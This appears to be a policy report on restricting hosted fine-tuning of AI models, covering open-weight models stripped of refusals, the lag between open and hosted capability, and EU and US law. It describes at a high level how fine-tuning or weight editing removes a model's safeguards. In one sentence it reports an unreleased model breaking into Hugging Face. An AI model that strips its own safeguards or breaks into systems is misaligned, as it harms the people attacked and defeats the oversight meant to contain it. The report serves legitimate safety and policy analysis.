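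To extend a cybersecurity programme to fine-tuning, developers would need broader checks than they use now. They can lift a few restrictions for someone approved to look for software flaws while the model continues to refuse requests about biological weapons. Fine-tuning is harder to confine because, as Qi and colleagues found, it can weaken refusals well beyond the subject of the training data. A security company that tuned a model on realistic attacks might therefore accidentally weaken its refusals in biology. To allow this tuning, the host would have to consider all the model's capabilities or run separate biological filters on the tuned copy.

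## Altered open models and the value of restricting hosted fine-tuning

Thousands of open-weight models that no longer refuse harmful requests are already in circulation. The Financial Times investigated them in May 2026, in an article that also appeared in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The developer of one free tool told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. The journalists worked with Alice, an AI security company, and found that altered models would answer requests about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation. They also removed the refusals from one of Meta's Llama models in less than 10 minutes.

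WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a report by the American broadcaster NPR, describes more than 6,000 models on one hosting site that were altered by editing their weights directly, compared with about 600 in 2024. According to a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, these outnumber the models on the site altered by other methods. A limit on fine-tuning alone would therefore not have stopped most of the altered models there.

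Running a large model still takes expensive hardware, but in September 2026 a company began selling online access to altered open-weight models. SC Media reported that customers could use a version of GLM-5.3 through a browser or an API. The company says it wants to help defenders reproduce what attackers do. Some security firms find this useful, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models. The company lets customers add their own filters and says it is working on preventing violence, but at launch it had no robust identity checks. Because it runs the models itself, it could still vet customers and watch for misuse.

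### What the download figures cannot show

These figures show that many people want models without refusals and can easily get them, but they are a poor measure of how many people use such models. The 13 million downloads average about 3,700 per altered model, but one person may download a model several times or never run it. The two counts of models probably overlap, so adding them would count some models twice. The download figure comes from someone with an interest in the tool's success.

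Nobody knows how many downloads led to harm, because people run these models on their own machines. The published figures are consistent with one download in 100,000 going to someone planning serious violence, which would be 130 downloads, or with one in ten million, which would be one or two.

NPR's evidence of misuse is anecdotal. A member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research explosives for an attack on a building, and a user of a cybercrime forum recommended a tool for altering models to someone who wanted to make scam calls. Neither case shows that the model gave useful help that the person could not have found elsewhere. Altered models also have legitimate uses, such as cybersecurity research and police simulations of terrorist attacks. Samuel Hunter of the Nebraska centre is more worried about encouragement than information, because some altered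 models respond enthusiastically to violent plans and might push an isolated person further.

### Whether restricting a host still protects anyone

The main argument against restricting hosted fine-tuning is that open models are easy to alter. An attacker who cannot tune a hosted model can download an open one, remove its refusals and use it without monitoring. If the two models are equally capable, the restriction burdens honest customers without protecting anyone. A sensible attacker would probably choose the open model even if hosted fine-tuning were available, since a host can inspect the training data and close the account. OpenAI uses similar reasoning in its clause on rivals, which allows weaker safeguards after a rival releases a comparable model.

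This argument fails while the best hosted models are ahead of open-weight ones. When a hosted model is the first to reach a dangerous ability, restricting its fine-tuning can keep an unsafeguarded version of that ability from the public until open-weight models reach it too. After that, the restriction protects little. The next hosted model may reach a more dangerous ability, which would start a new period of protection, so a sensible restriction would cover the newest models and lapse for older ones.

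In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the gap between hosted and open models in cybersecurity as preparation time, which defenders with access to the best hosted models can use to fix weaknesses before the same abilities become available without safeguards. The value of a restriction therefore depends on how long the gap lasts and what defenders do with it.

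### How far open models trail

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open-weight models took to match scores that proprietary models had already achieved. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

Other estimates are mostly longer. The research group Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its index of general capability, a gap about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity as of October. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its estimate is close to Epoch AI's four-month average.

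The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that GLM-5.2, released in June, roughly matched a hosted model from December 2025 in general ability and one from February 2026 in cybersecurity. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports a longer overall lag for that model.

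| Estimate | Models and ability measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, benchmark scores | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Leading open models, general ability | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open models, length of task | 4.4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | About 6 months |
| Digital Watch, on tests in April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | About 8 months |
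| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cybersecurity | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post analysing 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train towards public tests, deliberately or not. CAISI saw a similar gap with GLM-5.2. Z.AI had placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own private software test.

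A lag in months can also hide a large difference in ability when hosted models are improving quickly. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that Kimi K3 was about six months behind and said that "the months are denser now". UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in V8, the browser component that OpenAI also used to test Astra. They found that it never ran code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best hosted models did so on an average of 20 flaws.

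For someone with ordinary hardware, the lead is longer than these estimates suggest. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla compared hosted versions of the open models. The best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top of the index Mozilla used, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below. Mozilla's suggested set-up for Kimi K3 uses at least 64 specialised chips. A service that rents out altered versions of large models removes much of this hardware obstacle.

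In the government tests, CAISI ran the hosted models with their outer safeguards turned off, so the ordinary hosted versions would be less useful to an attacker than the scores suggest. AISI did not try to get the best performance from the open models, so a well-adapted one might be more useful than the scores suggest. An attacker today may have to choose between a stronger hosted model that often refuses and a weaker open one that never does. The best reason to restrict public fine-tuning of the stronger model is that it could remove those refusals.

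### Differences between fields and models

The lead depends on the dangerous ability in question. Moonshot's published scores, reported in ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro ahead of OpenAI's Astra on a test of command-line work, by 65.7% to 58.2%. But on ExploitBench, the test built from flaws in V8, Astra scored 100% and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 74.7%. Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data, which may account for some of that difference.

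On BioMysteryBench, a biology test, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 80.6%, Astra 78.9% and Claude Opus 5.5 81.9%. These scores give no sign that hosted models lead in biology as they do in hacking. However, a general biology test does not measure help with weapons, and an open model could match a hosted one in ordinary biology while knowing less about dangerous pathogens. None of the estimates in the table isolates dangerous biological ability, so a developer should not assume that it has a half-year lead in that area.

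OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. If open-weight models stayed six to seven months behind hosted models in cybersecurity, one would match Astra's hacking ability in March or early April 2027, and restricting customer fine-tuning of Astra would then protect much less. AISI warns that past lags do not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that hosted models made in the spring of 2026, so this rough forecast could be far off.

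The protection may already have ended for older models. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 matches GPT-5.2, a successor to GPT-5, in general ability. Limiting GPT-5 fine-tuning to selected customers therefore probably protects little now, unless GPT-5 contains more knowledge of dangerous biology than the open models do. This is even clearer for GPT-4.1, which is older.

Even a lead of half a year is useful only if defenders use the time. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six releases in a row, in tests that cost roughly $1,000 each. Software makers can respond by shipping fixes faster, but hospitals and small businesses often cannot change their systems that quickly, and preparing for a new pathogen may take years. A short delay would still postpone the danger, but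 it would leave less time to reduce it permanently.

### The marginal-risk method

The comparison with open models is an example of marginal-risk reasoning. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, compare open models with closed ones or with existing technologies such as web search. Their method has six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists. They designed it for the release of weights, but it also works for hosted fine-tuning. For a host that worries about a ransomware gang, the steps might look like this:

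1. Specify the threat: the gang tunes a hosted model to break into company networks.
2. Estimate the existing risk: what the gang could do with an altered GLM-5.3 and its current tools.
3. Examine existing defences, such as software updates and network monitoring.
4. Gather evidence of the added risk, by giving the same tasks to a maliciously tuned hosted model and an altered open one.
5. Judge how hard it would be to defend against the addition, including with the host's own monitoring.
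6. State the assumptions and uncertainties, such as the gang's budget and how long the hosted model will stay ahead.

Kapoor and colleagues surveyed seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and scams, and found that most earlier studies had not properly assessed marginal risk. This criticism was fair for studies that showed a model giving dangerous information without checking whether a search engine would give it too. Their conclusions about particular dangers have held up less well. In 2024 they cited automated searching for software flaws as an example of low marginal risk, but by 2026 leading models could find and exploit previously unreported flaws. They had already written that the risk would evolve with models' capabilities and society's defences.

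Whether a release appears to add risk can depend on the baseline and the test. Tse and colleagues write that a release adds minimal risk if it only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. But a hosted model's abilities are accessible only through its safeguards, so an open model of equal ability can still add risk. On Moonshot's internal hacking test, removing hacking material lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score from above to below that of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, another open-weight model, which scored 85.7%. On that test, Kimi's release did not advance what open models could do. On ExploitBench, however, it scored 20 points above GLM-5.3, the only other open-weight model with a score in Moonshot's comparison.

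### Why small increments add up

Hacking scores are already rising gradually, as Wallace and colleagues warned could happen through a series of small increments. In the British and American tests, GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench, and Kimi K3 scored 32% a month later. Moonshot has since reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 74.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The testers used different set-ups, so the exact differences mean little, but the best open-weight model's score rose from about a quarter to about three quarters in under five months.

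A defender of the marginal-risk method could correctly answer that withholding the latest model does not undo earlier releases, so a developer assessing the effect of its own decision should compare it with the world as it stands. But this comparison leaves out the effect on later decisions. Each release raises the baseline for the next developer and makes a slightly more dangerous model look acceptable, so the true marginal risk of a release includes the risk from later releases that it helps to justify.

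Developers can keep the marginal comparison and add a comparison with a fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's 2021 baseline for biology. They could also limit the total rise since some earlier date, and require direct evidence about danger once releases together reach that limit. Tse and colleagues propose deciding in advance which changes should trigger a new evaluation. For a host, the release of a stronger open model would be a natural trigger, because it may remove the reason for a restriction.

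### What restriction costs

When hosted fine-tuning is restricted, businesses can't fine-tune the strongest models for their own work, and prompting only partly replaces this. They can use open-weight models instead, but Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* notes that they then become responsible for infrastructure, security and legal compliance. Large companies can usually manage this more easily than small ones.

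Restriction can also increase dependence on a few suppliers. A host can raise its prices or retire a model. AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* describes how applications had to switch models or stop working when Anthropic retired two Claude models. Kapoor and colleagues add that only the developer of a closed model decides what behaviour is acceptable, and that many products built on the same model may fail in the same way. Hosted fine-tuning only partly reduces these problems because the customer never holds the model.

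Restricting hosted fine-tuning may even reduce safety if customers respond by moving to models with fewer safeguards. Mint's *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reports that unpredictable access to the leading American models is encouraging people to adopt Chinese open-weight ones. Price is also a strong reason to switch, so it is hard to tell how much restrictions contribute.

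Safeguards on hosted models can also block defenders. When OpenAI's unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face asked leading hosted models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. It used one of Z.AI's open-weight models instead. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* includes a critic's reply that developers should not open dangerous capabilities, because attackers adapt faster than organisations like hospitals. The episode is a good argument for giving defenders reliable access before an emergency, but a weaker one for giving everyone the means to remove refusals.

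These costs apply mainly to the most capable models. Mozilla's examples of the value of open AI include speech models for the Māori language and a small model that diagnoses disease in cassava leaves on a farmer's phone. A threshold based on whether a model can help with mass-casualty weapons or serious cyberattacks would not restrict such models.

### Preserving outside safety research

The loss to safety research is harder to avoid, because researchers often need to study the strongest models. Emergent misalignment, which researchers discovered partly through OpenAI's hosted service, was stronger in more capable models. If hosts stop offering fine-tuning, outsiders can repeat such experiments on open models, but they may learn about a problem months after it first appeared in a hosted one. Some research, including part of the work of AISI's Model Transparency team, also requires access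 to the weights. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a developer's safeguards can block legitimate experiments, and that retiring models prevents other researchers from checking published results.

Developers could preserve much of this research by giving approved researchers access that the public does not have. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) evaluates other ways to achieve the aims of open release. For fine-tuning, a developer could run researchers' training jobs on its own machines, keep the tuned copies there and monitor their use. It could also let researchers measure a model's internal activity without handing over the weights. As with other vetted access, there would be few users, and the developer would know who they were.

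Leading companies already give outsiders some access of this kind. CAISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their outer safeguards disabled, though it did not fine-tune them or remove their trained refusals. METR's review of gpt-oss had more to do with fine-tuning, but METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish. A researcher access scheme would be a poor substitute for a public service if the company could reject critical projects or suppress embarrassing results. It would work better if an independent body chose the projects, the company kept old versions available long enough for others to repeat the experiments, and researchers could publish everything except details that would help an attacker without the company's permission.

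Such a scheme would not help businesses that want a custom model, and it might exclude capable researchers who are not affiliated with a university or institute. Vetted commercial access could serve some businesses. Independent researchers would need a way to qualify through their past work or a sponsor, and probably help with the cost of computing.

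## How laws and government reviews treat fine-tuning

Developers still decide who may fine-tune their models. The European Union and three American states have passed laws on the most advanced AI models, but their provisions on fine-tuning mainly settle who is responsible for a model after someone has changed it. None sets a level of capability above which a developer must withhold fine-tuning from the public.

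### The European Union's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that develops it and offers it in Europe. Every provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. The provider of a model with "systemic risk", a class that includes the most advanced models, must also assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic.

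The Act does not settle who has these duties when another company fine-tunes the model, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of the new version only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

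Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens. Engineers commonly estimate six operations per weight per token, so training takes

6 × 10¹¹ × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Another company would become the provider of a modified version if it used more than a third of this, or 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Now suppose a customer fine-tunes the model on 100 examples of 500 tokens each, going through them five times. That makes 250,000 tokens and takes

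6 × 10¹¹ × (2.5 × 10⁵) = 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP,

about 27 million times less than the limit. The number of weights cancels out of the comparison, so for ordinary fine-tuning the test is roughly whether the customer trained on a third as much text as the developer did. Even the long attacks that O'Brien and colleagues ran to restore biological knowledge used only about 0.05% as much text as the original training.

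Developers often keep their training computation secret. A modifier who can't find out or estimate the figure must instead use a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other model. This substitute is much stricter for very large models. If a model took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, a company that knows the figure can use 50 times as much computation before becoming a provider as one that doesn't.

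A modifier who passes the limit has to document only the changes and the new training data. If the original model had systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the European Commission and take on the full risk assessment and mitigation duties. The Commission expects this to happen only in exceptional circumstances, according to its *General FAQ*. The guidelines are not legally binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

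The European Commission justifies the one-third rule on the grounds that a modification this large probably changes the model significantly, in ways the original provider could not reasonably foresee. That reasoning is sensible but incomplete, because a much smaller modification can also change a model significantly. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), an article on the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, advises companies not to rely on the fraction alone. It reports cases in which fine-tuning an open-weight model on a fairly small dataset quickly had a material effect on its capabilities.

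The most important passage for hosted fine-tuning is a footnote that leaves open whether the host or the customer is modifying the model. It suggests that the answer may depend on who controls the weights, which is normally the host. The Commission also treats any later development by the provider, or on its behalf, as part of the same model's lifecycle. The provider of a model with systemic risk must keep assessing the model throughout that lifecycle. A host that trains customers' copies of its own model might therefore have to include them in its risk assessment, however little computation each one took.

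Under the guidelines, a provider cannot get a model out of the systemic-risk class by citing its safeguards, which makes sense if users can remove them. The guidelines also exempt some open-source models from documentation duties, but only if the licence lets anyone modify the model freely. This gives developers a small incentive to allow fine-tuning, except for models with systemic risk, which are not eligible for the exemption.

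### Later changes and open release under the Code of Practice

Providers can show that they meet their duties by following the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) turns the Code's chapter on safety and security into a sample company policy. Under this policy, the developer runs quick tests after each stage of post-training. It repeats the full risk assessment before putting the model on the market and whenever the model's capabilities, propensities or conditions of use change materially. Because the policy includes propensities, it would require a new assessment for a model that has lost its refusals, even if its capabilities haven't changed.

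Publishing weights for download counts as putting a model on the market, so the developer must first judge the risk acceptable. METR's sample policy also sets a capability threshold for hacking, which a model reaches if it can solve, half the time, challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. The developer must then protect the weights from most thieves and check the identity of anyone who uses the model's advanced hacking abilities. These requirements would be hard to reconcile with open release, but METR notes that the Code does not prescribe these thresholds.

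The sample policy requires strong protection against theft only if a model is at least as capable as some model that anyone can download. This is marginal-risk reasoning, since a thief gains little by stealing a model weaker than one they could download. As open-weight models improve, the requirement will cover fewer older hosted models.

### State laws in force or about to take effect

California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, applies to "frontier models" trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification the developer later applies. A developer that used 9 × 10²⁵ operations for pretraining and 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning would therefore exceed the threshold. Someone who uses little computing power to fine-tune a downloaded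 frontier model probably would not become a "frontier developer", because the definition refers to the computing power that person has used or intends to use.

Under SB 53, deploying a model includes making it available to others for modification. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one, and this requirement covers releasing weights. But the law may not require another report if the developer later opens an unchanged model to hosted fine-tuning, because the model is neither new nor modified. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is stricter, since it lists enabling fine-tuning as a possible reason for a new review.

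Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the developer's capability thresholds and the safeguards they trigger, but the developer chooses both. California could therefore penalise a company for leaving public fine-tuning open past a certain threshold only if the company had promised to close it at that point.

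SB 53 also sets a baseline for judging danger. It excludes risks from information that people can already get in a similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore cannot dismiss the risk from information its model provides because a rival's open-weight model provides the same information. Like OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021, this rule stops the baseline from rising with each model release.

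New York and Illinois have largely copied California. New York's original RAISE Act set a minimum training cost of $100 million and separately covered models distilled from frontier models. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amended version drops both provisions and takes its definition of a frontier model, including the fine-tuning language, almost verbatim from California's SB 53. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the amendment in March 2026. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer that violates its own framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

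Illinois's SB 315 also counts later fine-tuning towards its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The Illinois and New York laws both take effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that Illinois is the first state to require independent safety audits. An auditor could check whether a company kept its promises about fine-tuning, but could not make it adopt stricter ones. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version of the bill from before it became law, did not count sharing a model mainly for research as deployment. This exclusion would make it easier to give outside researchers access.

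### California's vetoed bill

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, went much further in making the original developer responsible for what others did with its model. The text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. Someone who fine-tuned such a model counted as a developer in their own right only if they used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million. For a model just above the 10²⁶ threshold, that is about 30% of the original training compute, close to the EU's one-third.

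Below that limit, the original developer remained responsible for "covered model derivatives", which included unmodified copies and some fine-tuned ones. The developer had to take reasonable care to prevent the model and its derivatives from causing critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. It could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk that either would cause such harm. For a sufficiently dangerous model, this could have prohibited publishing the weights.

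Read literally, the bill counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would leave out nearly every copy made by a customer or an attacker. But the bill separately required developers to explain how they tested for risks from "post-training modifications", a term that included any fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards. A developer would therefore have had to consider cheap attacks before release, even if the resulting copies did not count as derivatives.

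SB 1047 would also have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model. This would have been the closest thing to a legal check on who may fine-tune, but someone removing a model's refusals with a few hundred examples would not have needed that much computing power.

### The federal review of open weights

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, reviewed whether to restrict models with widely available weights. It considered restricting the weights, monitoring the risks while preparing to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. NTIA (2024) recommended monitoring and advised against restricting the models then available. It proposed that the government collect and evaluate evidence to decide whether restrictions later become necessary.

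NTIA acknowledged that evidence for a restriction might appear only after developers had released models with the dangerous capabilities. A government cannot recall open weights once they are released, so this is a serious weakness in monitoring them, and testing before release helps only if someone can act on the results.

In 2026, British and American testers found that Kimi K3 could attack weakly defended business networks. Monitoring had identified the risk, but Moonshot still published the model's weights. NTIA's advice concerned the models of 2024, so it is weak support for leaving a model like Kimi K3 unrestricted. But many of the strongest open-weight models now come from China, and an American limit on publishing weights would not bind their developers.

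### Chinese models and proposals in Congress

Recent concern in Congress has focused on where open-weight models come from. In November 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two House committees, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese models. Its 12 recommendations include banning the models from federal systems and contract work and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

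Chinese open-weight models appeal to companies partly because they can be fine-tuned. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that Airbnb told the House committees that proprietary models offered "limited flexibility". Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anysphere disclosed this only after releasing the model. A ban on Chinese models would therefore have to specify whether it covers versions that American companies have retrained, such as Anysphere's.

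The recommendations would limit which models federal agencies and their contractors can use, and therefore fine-tune. They set no capability threshold and would leave most businesses free to download and retrain Chinese models. The chairs also want more American open-weight models. In a July statement, the House Committee on Homeland Security supported strengthening them, with safeguards for sensitive and high-risk uses. Uren considers this the report's best idea but finds the report vague about the specific security risks. More American models might reduce dependence on China, but they would not stop people from removing refusals.

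Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three other proposals in Congress that would give the government more direct power by letting it block dangerous models: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. None is law. Blocking a model's release would also keep the public from fine-tuning it. To control fine-tuning separately, a regulator would need the power to approve a model for chat while refusing hosted fine-tuning or publication of the weights.

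### Why compute limits miss cheap fine-tuning

The table shows what each rule would mean for a customer or attacker who removes a model's refusals with a small dataset.

| Rule | Compute limit | Consequence of a cheap run that removes refusals |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | More than a third of the original training | Modifier does not become a provider under the compute test; a host may have to include the copy in its risk assessment |
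| California, New York and Illinois | More than 10²⁶ operations in total | Modifier probably has no duties; the original developer's framework may or may not cover the risk |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | At least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and more than $10 million for fine-tuning | Original developer must consider the risk before release |

One advantage of compute limits is that a company can estimate its computation before training and so tell whether a law will apply. Another is that a small business that fine-tunes a model to sort customer emails avoids the duties of a major AI developer. Computation is also a reasonable measure for deciding who should document a large new body of training data.

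The amount of compute used for fine-tuning is a poor measure of how dangerous the resulting model is. Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals for less than $0.20, and the number of examples needed to do this does not grow in proportion to the amount of pretraining text. A lower compute limit would not solve the problem, because any limit low enough to cover such a run would also cover almost every legitimate customer, and someone planning an attack would not register as a provider anyway.

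Compute limits can also miss dangerous models, and California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models behind the frontier may one day need further legislation. The EU is better prepared because the Commission can classify a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities or impact, however much compute it took. But the EU's standard is whether a model matches the most advanced ones, and the Commission expects that level to rise over time, so a model could fall below it while remaining just as useful to an attacker. A fixed capability threshold would avoid this problem.

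A law aimed at dangerous fine-tuning would therefore have to place the main duty on the developer or host that provides access. The law could still use the amount of computation to decide which companies must test their models. Whether a company may then offer fine-tuning or publish weights would depend on what a maliciously fine-tuned version can do and which safeguards would remain.
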